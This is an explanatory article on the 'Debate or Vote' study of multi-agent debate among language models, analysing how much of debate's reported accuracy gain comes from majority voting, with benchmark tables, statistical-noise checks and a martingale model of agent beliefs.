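# "Debate or Vote": how much of the gain from multi-agent debate between language models comes from majority voting

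## What is multi-agent debate, and why was it thought to help?

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a large language model (a program that generates text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The procedure usually ends with a vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found in *Debate or Vote* that a majority vote over the copies' first answers, given before they see one another's work, yields most of the gain in accuracy that earlier research had credited to the debate.

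### One debate, step by step

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a short debate over a school arithmetic problem. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems.

Two agents, each a running copy of the model, first answer independently. One gets 595. The other sets up muddled algebra, tries a few values and gets 225. Each agent then receives the other's full solution and a request for an updated response. The first keeps 595. The second now accepts that there are 140 rubies, but it wrongly subtracts 35 from the emeralds and gets 560. After another exchange it switches to 595, so the final vote is unanimous. Du and colleagues call the independent answers "round 1". Choi and colleagues call them round 0, which is handier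 because the round number then equals the number of exchanges. By that count, this debate took two rounds.

In this case the exchange did real work, since a vote at round 0 would have been a tie. But add a third agent that also starts with 595, and a vote at round 0 gives the right answer at once. The debate would still have ended on 595 and would still have looked like a success. Because the procedure ends in a vote, its advantage over one agent has two parts:

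$$A_{\text{debate}} - A_{\text{one}} = (A_{\text{vote}} - A_{\text{one}}) + (A_{\text{debate}} - A_{\text{vote}})$$

Here $A_{\text{one}}$ is the single-agent baseline, the average accuracy of one model answering once. $A_{\text{vote}}$ is the accuracy of a vote over the round 0 answers, and $A_{\text{debate}}$ is the accuracy of a vote after the last debate round. The first bracket comes from having several answers and requires no communication. Only the second bracket measures the effect of the agents' exchange, and it can be negative. The two brackets cannot be separated if an experiment reports only $A_{\text{debate}}$ and $A_{\text{one}}$.

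*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, lists a final vote among the field's default choices, along with letting every agent read every other agent's answer word for word. It attributes these defaults to convention rather than systematic comparison.

### Why a vote alone helps

Majority voting means taking the most frequent of several independent answers, even if that answer has less than half the votes. Applied to several sampled chains of reasoning from one model, it goes by the name of self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced. They prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled $m$ solutions, ignored the reasoning and counted the final answers $a_i$:

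$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 samples per question. The model generated each sample independently.

Their explanation is that different sound lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. Suppose a model is asked a question five times, is right 40% of the time, and never gives the same wrong answer twice. The right answer appears at least twice, and so wins, 66% of the time. If it appears once, all five answers tie, and a random pick selects it one time in five. The vote is therefore right about 71% of the time, even though the model is usually wrong. If every mistake gives the same wrong answer, the vote is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than asking once. Voting amplifies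 whichever answer the model gives most often, so it helps when errors are scattered and hurts when one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

### The founding claim

Du and colleagues compared debate with a vote, at least on some tasks. They used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early 2023 ChatGPT model, mainly with three agents and two rounds of debate. It is unclear whether the two rounds include the agents' initial independent answers, and later researchers have read it both ways. The three reasoning tasks were evaluating arithmetic expressions with six numbers, solving GSM8K problems, and choosing a good move in a chess game, which a chess engine scored.

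| Task | One agent | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (% correct) | 67.0 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K (% correct) | 77.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Chess move (engine's score) | 91.4 | 102.2 | 122.9 |

On arithmetic, voting accounts for 2 of the 14.8 points gained and debate for nearly all the rest. This is the paper's strongest evidence for debate, although such scores also depend on how a program extracts the final number from a free-text reply. On GSM8K, voting and debate each add four points. But the test had only 100 problems and the reported margins of error run from 3.5 to 4.2 points, so the four points added by debate could easily be noise.

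Three further tasks concerned facts: biographies of computer scientists, the multiple-choice exam benchmark MMLU, and legal chess moves. Debate scored higher than a single agent on all three, with 71.1% against 63.9% on MMLU. Du and colleagues did not compare debate with majority voting on these tasks, because they considered individual responses hard to compare. That reason is fair for biographies but less convincing for MMLU, where each answer is a letter.

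Du and colleagues also found that in some debates every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still finished with the right one, which no vote over the first answers could achieve. Accuracy on arithmetic rose with more agents, and with more rounds up to about four. In 2023, it therefore seemed reasonable to think that debate helped because agents could find one another's mistakes. But they also saw debates settle on a wrong answer, which the agents then confidently affirmed.

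### Doubts before August 2025

One weakness of this comparison was that debate generated more answers than the vote. The vote counted three answers, while a three-agent debate generates three more in every debate round. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reran the GSM8K experiment with the same model and prompts, on all 1,319 test problems instead of 100. With three agents and two debate rounds, debate produced nine answers and scored 83.0%, while a vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. This comparison used a matched budget, meaning that both methods could generate the same number of answers. A vote over only three answers reached 82.5%, so the exchange between agents added little even when debate had the larger budget. Huang and colleagues were mainly studying self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer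 without outside feedback, and found that it tended to lower accuracy. They concluded that debate is another way to make samples consistent, with the model doing the counting.

Other comparisons had more mixed results. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, tested several debate and non-debate methods on seven datasets with GPT-3.5. On the clinical questions of MMLU, self-consistency scored 78% at its best setting, against 73% for the debate procedure of Du and colleagues. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, debate led by 64% to 60%. No method was best on every dataset. Debate was also more sensitive to its settings, and it improved markedly when Smit and colleagues adjusted how strongly they prompted agents to agree. These results suggest that debate can help, but not reliably.

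The prompt also affects how debate compares with a single agent. When Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, included a worked example of the task in both prompts, a single agent averaged 75.6% over three reasoning benchmarks and a three-agent debate averaged 73.9%. Without the example, debate led by about four points. Some of debate's reported advantage may therefore have come from comparing it with an agent that had poor instructions. But two of the three benchmarks contributed only 100 questions each, so gaps of this size are unreliable.

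In the broadest of these evaluations, *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (February 2025), Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks, giving 36 settings per method. Each method significantly beat a single agent told to think step by step in at most 20% of its settings. Self-consistency, where it applied, usually did best. Compared with a plain single agent, some debate methods corrected many wrong answers but also made many right answers wrong. The more cautious methods made fewer changes of both kinds. Letting agents draw on two different models improved every debate method they tried it on.

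In *Multi-LLM Debate* (NeurIPS 2024), Estornell and Liu model each answer as the expression of an underlying idea, or "latent concept", which an agent infers from the question and the answers it reads. Each answer an agent reads multiplies the weight of the ideas that would make that answer likely. If one idea makes an answer twice as likely as a rival idea does, eight copies of the answer shift the odds by a factor of $2^8 = 256$. They prove that as the number of identical agents grows, the probability that a debate round changes the group's most likely idea falls to zero. Similar agents settle on the majority opinion, even when it is a shared misconception.

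In their experiments, six copies of GPT-3.5 scored 74% on MMLU after debating and one copy alone scored 73%, which fits the theorem. On arithmetic, the six copies scored 88% after debating and one copy alone scored 53%. Because this compares debate with a single model and not with a vote among the six, the 35-point gain could come from either bracket of the sum above.

By mid-2025 there was good reason to doubt that debate beats a vote, but less understanding of why it might not. Most evaluations compared whole procedures, which often differed in prompts, roles and budgets. Huang and colleagues had isolated the effect of the exchange between agents most cleanly, but only for one model on one benchmark. Estornell and Liu's theorems concern the limit of very many agents, while actual debates commonly use three to six. No one had explained why debate adds so little on average when it plainly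 corrects some mistakes. To address these gaps, Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks and proposed a theoretical model in which an agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round.

### Judged debate is a different proposal

The word "debate" has an older use in AI safety. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a judge, ideally a human, decides between them. The purpose was to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. People may be unable to assess such a system's answers directly, but they might still recognise which side of an argument has the better case. The paper's only experiment was a basic one on images of handwritten digits.

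Researchers then tested debate with language models. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used reading-comprehension questions where only the debaters could see the passage. Debate between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to mathematics, coding, logic and images. On every task, judges did better with debate than with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, when that answer was assigned at random. But when judges could see all the information, they did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

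Two studies from 2026 narrow down when debate works. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judgments in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a combined accuracy measure. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Rebuttals after the critic's opening statement added no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are few.

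Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Reading a debate raised the share of correct judgments from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. The gain is substantial, but judges chose between two options, so 57.6% is not far above guessing. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

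"Debate or Vote" does not settle whether judged debate works, because judged debate and multi-agent debate have different baselines. Peers in a multi-agent debate can all attempt the question, and they are usually copies of one model, so reading another agent's answer is a lot like drawing another sample from the same source. The natural test is whether the exchange beats a majority vote over the samples. In the usual form of judged debate, a vote would always tie because the two debaters must defend opposite answers, so the test is whether the judge does better with the arguments than without them. The arguments may contain something the judge lacks, such as a test case that breaks a program it could check but not write, or a quotation from a passage it cannot see, which polling more copies of the judge would not supply.

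## What did Choi, Zhu and Li test, and what did they find?

To separate the gain from voting from the gain from debate itself, Choi and colleagues scored the same kind of group twice, once by a vote over its agents' independent answers and once by a vote after the agents had debated. They presented the work at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

### The design

The main experiments used two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each debate had five agents running the same model. The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word, was 1.0, so identical agents could give different answers. Replies were limited to 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words.

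In each debate round, all the agents revised their answers at the same time, with a prompt to treat the answers they read as advice. Choi, Zhu and Li tested three layouts, which differed in whose answers each agent read. In the decentralized layout, which follows Du and colleagues, every agent read every other agent's answer. In the sparse layout, the agents formed a ring and read only their neighbours' answers. In the centralized layout, one agent collected the others' answers and wrote the updated response. Debates ran for two, three or five rounds after the agents had first answered independently. The single-agent baseline was an average over five runs.

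Two of the seven benchmarks require a numerical answer: GSM8K and a set of random arithmetic expressions of the form a + b × c + d − e ÷ f. The other five are multiple choice. They are the professional medicine and formal logic sections of MMLU, HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a passage), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), and HH-RLHF, where the model must pick which of two chatbot responses human raters preferred.

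### The averages

Average accuracy over the seven benchmarks, in percent, came out as follows.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Decentralized debate, 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 73.8 / 71.1 / 70.5 | 69.3 / 67.9 / 67.6 |
| Sparse debate, 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 73.3 / 72.2 / 71.6 | 69.9 / 67.9 / 67.5 |
| Centralized debate, 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 65.5 / 66.1 / 66.7 | 60.9 / 60.5 / 56.7 |

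On average, voting added 4.9 points to the score of a single Qwen agent and 10.4 points to that of a single Llama agent. Even the best debate setting for each model scored lower than voting, by 3.1 points for Qwen and 2.5 points for Llama. Voting therefore gained more than debate did, so the abstract's claim that voting accounts for "most" of the gain is an understatement. Choi and colleagues put it more bluntly in their conference slides, where they wrote that "Debate is no better than Voting".

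Longer debates did worse in the decentralized and sparse layouts, where both models' averages fell from two rounds to three and again from three to five. Only centralized debate with Qwen improved with length, and it started more than six points below a single agent.

"Debate or Vote" also states that debate consistently outperforms the single-agent baseline, but in its own results, half of the 18 debate settings did worse on average than asking one model once. Six of the nine Qwen settings averaged below 72.0%, as did all three centralized settings for Llama.

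The comparison also favored debate. The vote used five answers, while a two-round decentralized debate generated 15 and a five-round debate 30, and the agents also had to read one another's replies. Picking the best of nine debate settings after seeing the scores favors debate further. With a matched budget, the vote would probably have done somewhat better, as it did in the GSM8K test by Huang and colleagues.

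### Most of Qwen's gap is arithmetic

The results differ greatly between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. The next table compares the vote with two-round decentralized debate, the best setting for Qwen and close to the best for Llama.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen debate | Qwen vote | Llama debate | Llama vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
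| GSM8K | 300 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic | 126 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 300 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 300 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 300 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 52.3 | 49.7 |

For Qwen, voting's 23-point lead on arithmetic adds 3.3 points to its lead in the averages, which is more than the whole lead. Without arithmetic, debate averages 73.4% and voting 73.2%. Without GSM8K as well, debate leads by 70.3% to 69.1%. A single Qwen agent averages 67.2% on those five remaining benchmarks, so voting accounts for 1.9 of the 3.2 points gained by debate, or about 60%. That is still "most" of the gain, but much less than the paper's stronger statement that the majority vote "does essentially all the work" implies.

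Llama's results are less lopsided. On the five multiple-choice benchmarks, voting averages 66.1% and debate 64.7%, so voting still leads when mathematics is excluded.

It makes sense that voting does best on numerical questions, where wrong answers can scatter more widely than among four options. That explains why the vote reached 99% on arithmetic with Qwen, but not why debate fell to 76%, below the 81.4% of a single agent. Debating lowered the arithmetic score, though it may not have made the agents' answers worse.

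### How much of this is noise?

Small test sets make many of these gaps hard to interpret. If a method's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent questions, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 126 questions and an accuracy of 54%, the standard error is 4.4 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±8.7 points. With 300 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2.3 points and the margin is about ±4.5 points.

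Qwen's debate beat the vote by only three questions on professional medicine, two on formal logic, eight on CommonsenseQA and three on HH-RLHF. The paper also gives two different values for the same formal logic setting, two-round decentralized debate. It gets 70 of the 126 questions right in the main table and 66 in a later one. The vote got 68, so debate wins in the first table and loses in the second. The HH-RLHF result is weak evidence in any case, since guessing would score 50%.

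Because the two methods answered the same questions, a sharper test looks only at the questions that one method got right and the other got wrong. If the methods were equally good, the difference in the number of questions they got right would have a standard error of roughly the square root of the number of these disagreements. The paper doesn't report that number, but its scores set an upper limit. On arithmetic, Qwen's vote missed one question, so debate can have beaten it on at most one question and lost to it on at most 24. That allows at most 25 disagreements and a standard error of 5, against a gap of 23 questions. On GSM8K the vote missed 18 questions, which allows at most 52 disagreements and a standard error of about 7, against a gap of 16. Llama's 24-question gap on GSM8K is also large compared with its standard error, but its seven-question gap on arithmetic might not be.

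Voting's lead is solid on GSM8K with both models and on arithmetic with Qwen. The results on the other five benchmarks don't show which method is better. Averaged over those five, debate leads by 1.3 points with Qwen, and voting leads by 1.4 with Llama. If the scores are treated as independent, each gap has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so both are compatible with no difference or with a true advantage of two points for either method. Pairing the two methods' answers question by question would probably narrow that range.

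### Larger models, personas and summaries

Choi and colleagues also tested settings where debate might help more. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate 94.0%. On HellaSwag both scored 86.7%, barely above the single agent's 86.2%. With three agents running GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, one round of debate scored within one point of the vote on each of four benchmarks, sometimes above it and sometimes below. More rounds did not help. These results agree with the main finding but are a weak test of it, because several of the scores were already so high that they left little room for improvement.

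A single 32B agent scored 75.7% on GSM8K, eleven points below the 7B model from the same family. This is probably because many of its replies hit the 512-token limit or ended in a form the scoring program could not read, rather than because the larger model is worse at grade-school math. If so, part of the 19-point gain from voting came from making up for unreadable replies rather than from outvoting bad reasoning.

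The persona test gave each agent a different role in its instructions, but all of them ran Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM8K, the roles were assistant, mathematician, lawyer, economist and programmer, and the vote scored 93.7% against 89.0% for the best debate. On professional medicine, where the roles included a doctor and a psychologist, the best debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%. All six decentralized and sparse settings beat the vote there, by three to five questions out of 272. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that task-specific personas may help debate. It is debate's best result in the paper's extra tests, but the six settings share the same questions and differ only in length and layout, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

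In the last test, agents summarised 30 news articles. There is no obvious way to take a majority vote over summaries, so Choi and colleagues tracked the best agent's ROUGE score at each round, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. ROUGE-1, which counts single words, rose from 0.276 before debate to 0.283 after three rounds, while a version based on longer shared sequences fell slightly. This suggests that debate made little difference, but the test did not compare debate with voting on open-ended writing.

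### Reading the answer can reverse the result

Choi and colleagues compared two ways of extracting the final answer from a reply, their own and that of Du and colleagues, using Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. Whether debate or voting ranked higher depended on which extraction method they used.

| Method | Extraction of Du and colleagues | Fixed answer format |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.2 | 87.1 |
| Majority vote | 67.0 | 94.0 |
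| Debate, 2 rounds | 75.3 | 88.7 |

The code Du and colleagues released shows how such a scorer can go wrong. They prompt agents to put the final number in a LaTeX box, which encloses it in curly braces. The scoring script searches for braces that contain only digits and a few punctuation marks. If it finds none, it takes the last number in the reply. If an agent solves the treasure-chest problem correctly but writes "595 gems" inside the braces and then adds that 280 of them are emeralds, the script records 280. If an agent writes 1,200 without braces, the script splits the number at the comma and records 200.

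Choi and colleagues instead told every agent to end with its answer in a set form, such as "{final answer: 123}". This raised the vote's score by 27 points and debate's by 13. With the older extraction method, the vote had scored less than a point above a single agent. Voting would have corrected scattered misreadings, so extraction probably failed on most of the five replies to the same question, as it would when the right answer contains a comma or the model habitually adds a unit. Debate may have given agents a second chance to write the answer in a readable form, which would have raised its score without any improvement in reasoning.

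The check shows that answer extraction alone can turn a five-point loss for debate into an eight-point win, so any reported gain from debate that depends on loose extraction is suspect. But it does not show that the original gains were an artefact of extraction. Du and colleagues used GPT-3.5, while the check used a different model, which may format its answers differently. The check also covered only GSM8K, where debate's original lead over voting was within the noise. Du and colleagues reported a much larger advantage on arithmetic, where their code splits the reply at the spaces and takes the last piece that reads as a number. Choi and colleagues did not test that rule. Their own arithmetic experiment, which used similar expressions and a fixed format, strongly favoured voting, but it also used different models from the original.

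A fixed format does not remove the problem entirely. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (*Who Convinced Whom?*, 2026) followed the debate protocol of Choi and colleagues with three agents and three small models, and found that unreadable answers were most common in round 0. Scoring those answers as wrong makes the vote look worse than it is. When they kept only the multiple-choice questions on which every answer was readable, debate led the vote by 1.2 points with two models and by an inconclusive 0.5 points with the third. Debate with Qwen had a similarly small lead on multiple choice in the earlier experiment.

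The opposite error, which lowers debate's score, can also occur. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) found that some debate transcripts grew until they filled the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Agents then returned empty final answers, which counted as wrong. Debate trailed a vote with a matched budget by 1.8 points, but the gap fell below 0.1 points when they reran the affected debates with a larger window. They also scored each reply's last stated answer, because debating agents often quote one another before giving their own.

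The 512-token limit in Choi and colleagues' experiments could have had a similar effect if agents ran out of tokens discussing four other solutions before they reached a final answer. This may explain Qwen's poor arithmetic scores in debate. Alternatively, agents with the right sum may have abandoned it after reading wrong ones. Counting the unreadable replies in each round would help distinguish between these explanations.

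## Why might debate leave the agents no more accurate on average?

Debate changes agents' answers, so where it adds little accuracy, corrections (changes from a wrong answer to the right one) and subversions (changes from the right answer to a wrong one) must roughly cancel out. Choi and colleagues proposed a model of debate in which the two balance on average, however long the debate runs.

### An agent as a set of weights

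Suppose a question has $K$ possible answers. In the model, each agent holds a positive weight $\alpha^{(k)}$ for every answer $k$. To respond, it first draws a set of probabilities $\theta$ from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a standard way of generating random probabilities that sum to one. It then draws one answer $y$ using those probabilities:

$$\theta \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha), \qquad y \sim \text{Categorical}(\theta)$$

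The first draw stands for the model's uncertainty about the question, and the second for the randomness in how it generates text. Averaged over both, the probability of an answer is its share of the total weight:

$$P(y = k) = \frac{\alpha^{(k)}}{\sum_{j} \alpha^{(j)}}$$

This probability is the agent's belief in answer $k$. An agent with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, written (3, 2), has a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. Weights of (300, 200) give the same belief but make it much harder to change.

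In a debate round, the agent reads the previous answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. If it starts at (3, 2) and reads four right answers and one wrong one, it moves to (7, 3), and its belief in the right answer rises to 0.7.

This resembles the Pólya urn, a classic puzzle in probability. An urn holds three red balls and two blue ones. Someone draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. A red draw makes red more likely next time and a blue draw makes it less likely, but the expected share of red balls stays at 60%.

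### What the model implies for voting

Choi and colleagues' first theorem concerns the independent answers, before any exchange. It assumes homogeneous agents, which share the same model and the same initial beliefs, and it assumes that the right answer is the most likely one. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between an agent's belief in the right answer and its belief in the runner-up. If the number of agents $N$ is greater than $K/\Delta^2$, then

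$$P(\text{vote is wrong}) \le e^{-(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\, - 1)^2}$$

The vote can go wrong only if the vote shares differ from the underlying probabilities by at least $\Delta$ in total, and the probability of a deviation that large falls exponentially as the group grows.

The bound is of little use for groups of realistic size. With four options and a margin of 0.2, it requires more than 100 agents, and it takes 746 agents to guarantee 95% accuracy. The main experiments used five. For a group that small, it is better to compute the vote's accuracy directly. If each agent picks the right option with probability 0.4 and each of three wrong ones with probability 0.2, a five-agent vote with random tie-breaking is right 51% of the time. Choi and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for any number of agents, provided each is right more than half the time, but it is loose too. For five agents that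 are each right 60% of the time, it guarantees only 9.5% accuracy, while the true figure is 68.3%.

### Why the average belief stays the same

The second theorem concerns the debate itself, and its proof takes only a few lines. Let $p$ be an agent's current belief in the right answer, $S$ its total weight, $n$ the number of answers it reads and $C$ the number of those that are right. The weight on the right answer grows from $Sp$ to $Sp + C$, and the total grows from $S$ to $S + n$. If the agents whose answers it reads also have an average belief of $p$, then the expected value of $C$ is $np$, so

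$$E[p_{\text{next}}] = \frac{Sp + np}{S + n} = p$$

An agent's belief is then a martingale, a random sequence whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. A particular debate may raise or lower the belief, but the expected change is zero. *Prepare Reasoning Language Models for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) derives the same result from a model based on this one.

The condition on neighbours matters. It requires that the average belief of the agents that agent $i$ reads, a group $\mathcal{N}(i)$ that includes agent $i$ itself, equal agent $i$'s own belief:

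$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(i)|} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} p_j = p_i$$

Homogeneous agents that all read one another satisfy this condition in every round, because they see the same answers, add the same counts and keep identical beliefs. Agents arranged in a line or a ring see different answers, so their beliefs can diverge. Choi and colleagues give the example of four agents in a ring, each starting with weights (1, 1), where only agent 1 answers correctly. Agents 2 and 4 read that answer, but agent 3, on the far side, does not. Agent 3's belief falls to 0.2, while the others' falls to 0.4. In the next round, agent 3 reads answers from agents 2, 3 and 4, whose average belief is one third, so its own belief is expected to rise to 0.25.

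This failure has a limited effect. If all the agents start with the same belief, then before the debate begins, each agent's expected belief in any later round still equals that initial value, whatever the layout. This follows from the same algebra, because an agent's total weight depends on how many answers it reads, not on what they are. The ring only makes the direction of an agent's next change in belief partly predictable once the debate is under way.

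For agents that start with different beliefs, Choi and colleagues define a collective belief, the group's total weight on the right answer divided by its total weight on all answers. They show that it is a martingale if the agents have equal total weights and all read one another. If the total weights are unequal, the unweighted average of the agents' beliefs can rise. Suppose an agent with weights of 90 on the right answer and 10 on the wrong one debates an agent with weights of 1 and 1. Their average belief in the right answer rises from 0.70 to about 0.75, since the poorly informed agent's belief changes much more than the well-informed agent's.

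### The average can hold while the vote gets worse

The accuracy of the final vote can change even when the average belief stays constant. For example, if five fully connected agents with weights (3, 2) are each right with probability 0.6, a vote over their independent answers is right with probability 0.683. The next table shows the effect of one debate round, depending on how many of the five first answers were right.

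| Right answers at round 0 | Probability | Each agent's new belief | Chance that the next vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.3 | 0.163 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.4 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.346 | 0.6 | 0.683 |
| 4 | 0.259 | 0.7 | 0.837 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.8 | 0.942 |

Weighting each row by its probability gives an average belief of 0.6, as the theorem requires. The same calculation for the vote gives 0.667, down from 0.683. A second round lowers the vote's figure to 0.662.

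The vote becomes less accurate because the agents have all read the same answers, so their new answers are correlated. The correlation between any two agents is only 0.05 after one round, but voting relies on independent errors cancelling out, and even a weak correlation reduces how much they cancel. In this example, the round turns a right vote into a wrong one 15.6% of the time and a wrong vote into a right one 14.1% of the time.

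The theorem is about an individual agent's belief, so it doesn't rule out debate beating a majority vote. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) overstates the result when it says Choi and colleagues proved that debate cannot beat the vote in expectation. In some cases within the theorem's own model, it does. If the five agents start with weights (2, 3), so that the wrong answer is more likely, the first vote is right with probability 0.317 and the vote after one round of debate with probability 0.333. A single agent would score 0.4, so debate only undoes a little of the harm done by voting.

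The agents' average accuracy can change without changing the accuracy of their vote, and vice versa. If all five agents in the first example copied one agent chosen at random, their average accuracy would stay at 0.6, but the vote's accuracy would fall to 0.6. If they all adopted the majority answer instead, their average accuracy would rise to 0.683, but the final vote would be no more accurate than the first. So whether average accuracy rises or stays flat during a debate doesn't show whether debate beats voting.

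### The model leaves out the arguments

The main objection to this explanation is that agents in the model only count answers. A careful derivation and a lucky guess each add one to the weight of an answer. Debate is supposed to help because agents read one another's reasoning and can spot mistakes in it, but a model without reasoning cannot test that idea. Debate leaves average accuracy unchanged in this model because the model assumes that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive.

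This result depends on right and wrong answers being equally persuasive. Suppose that in the worked example each right answer adds 1.5 to an agent's weight and each wrong answer still adds 1, as might happen if sound reasoning were somewhat more convincing. After one round the average belief rises from 0.6 to 0.647, and the vote is right with probability 0.738, up from 0.683 for the first vote. If wrong answers were more persuasive, debate would make the agents less accurate. Zhu and colleagues use the same model but give more weight to confident answers, which produces an upward drift provided that confident answers are more likely to be right. They also acknowledge that the original version "reduces belief updates to simple counting", and that it ignores the order in which agents read answers and any improvement from an agent's own reflection.

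Calling the update Bayesian raises a related problem. Adding counts to Dirichlet weights is the correct way to learn how often agents give each answer, but it is a poor way to learn which answer is right unless the most common one happens to be. An agent that could check a proof would have better evidence of correctness than the count.

So the theorem shows that debate does not raise average accuracy if agents respond to answers in this neutral way. Experiments are needed to test whether real agents do.

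### Accuracy from round to round

Choi and colleagues measured the five agents' average accuracy after each round of fully connected debate, before any vote, and described the results as essentially flat. They call the independent answers round 0, so round 1 should be the state after the first exchange. The results support this reading, because independent answers should be about as accurate as a single agent's, but Qwen's round 1 accuracy on arithmetic is 27 points lower. The single-agent baseline can therefore stand in for the missing round 0. All figures are percentages.

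| Benchmark | Qwen, one agent | Qwen, round 1 | Qwen, round 5 | Llama, one agent | Llama, round 1 | Llama, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 54.0 | 49.4 | 73.2 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 73.9 | 65.5 | 65.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 74.4 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 49.4 | 40.5 | 37.9 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 62.9 |
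| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 82.3 | 83.4 | 67.7 | 71.7 | 73.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 46.1 | 45.6 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 51.7 |

On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the prediction that debate leaves average accuracy unchanged holds fairly well. Averaged over those five, Qwen scores 67.2% alone and 67.4% after the first exchange, and Llama goes from 57.4% to 59.2%. Qwen's later rounds are also mostly flat, with accuracy on four of the seven benchmarks moving by about a point or less between rounds 1 and 5. On formal logic, however, its accuracy falls in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%. With 126 questions this could partly be chance, but it looks more like a drift toward wrong answers than a process that favors neither right nor wrong ones.

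The martingale model fits the two numerical benchmarks badly. On these benchmarks, both language models lose between 8 and 27 points of accuracy in the first exchange, where a martingale predicts no average change. The published series starts after that exchange, so it leaves out the largest change in the debate.

It is unclear how much of this loss comes from agents changing their minds. After two rounds on arithmetic, the average Qwen agent was right 49% of the time, but the group's vote was right 76% of the time. That can only happen if the wrong answers remained scattered. Agents that had persuaded one another of a wrong sum would tend to agree on it, so the pattern fits better with replies that ran out of tokens or ended in an unreadable form. In that case, the drop is weak evidence about persuasion and neither supports nor undermines the model.

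Choi and colleagues also ran a more direct test, on formal logic with the ring layout. They recorded the agents' average accuracy, ran the next debate round five times from the same point, and compared the average result with the starting value. Over three rounds and two models, the two never differed by more than 2.3 percentage points. In one case, accuracy was 40.0% before the round and averaged 41.0% across the five runs. The model labels in these results may be swapped, since the values listed for Qwen are close to Llama's single-agent score and vice versa, but the changes are small either way.

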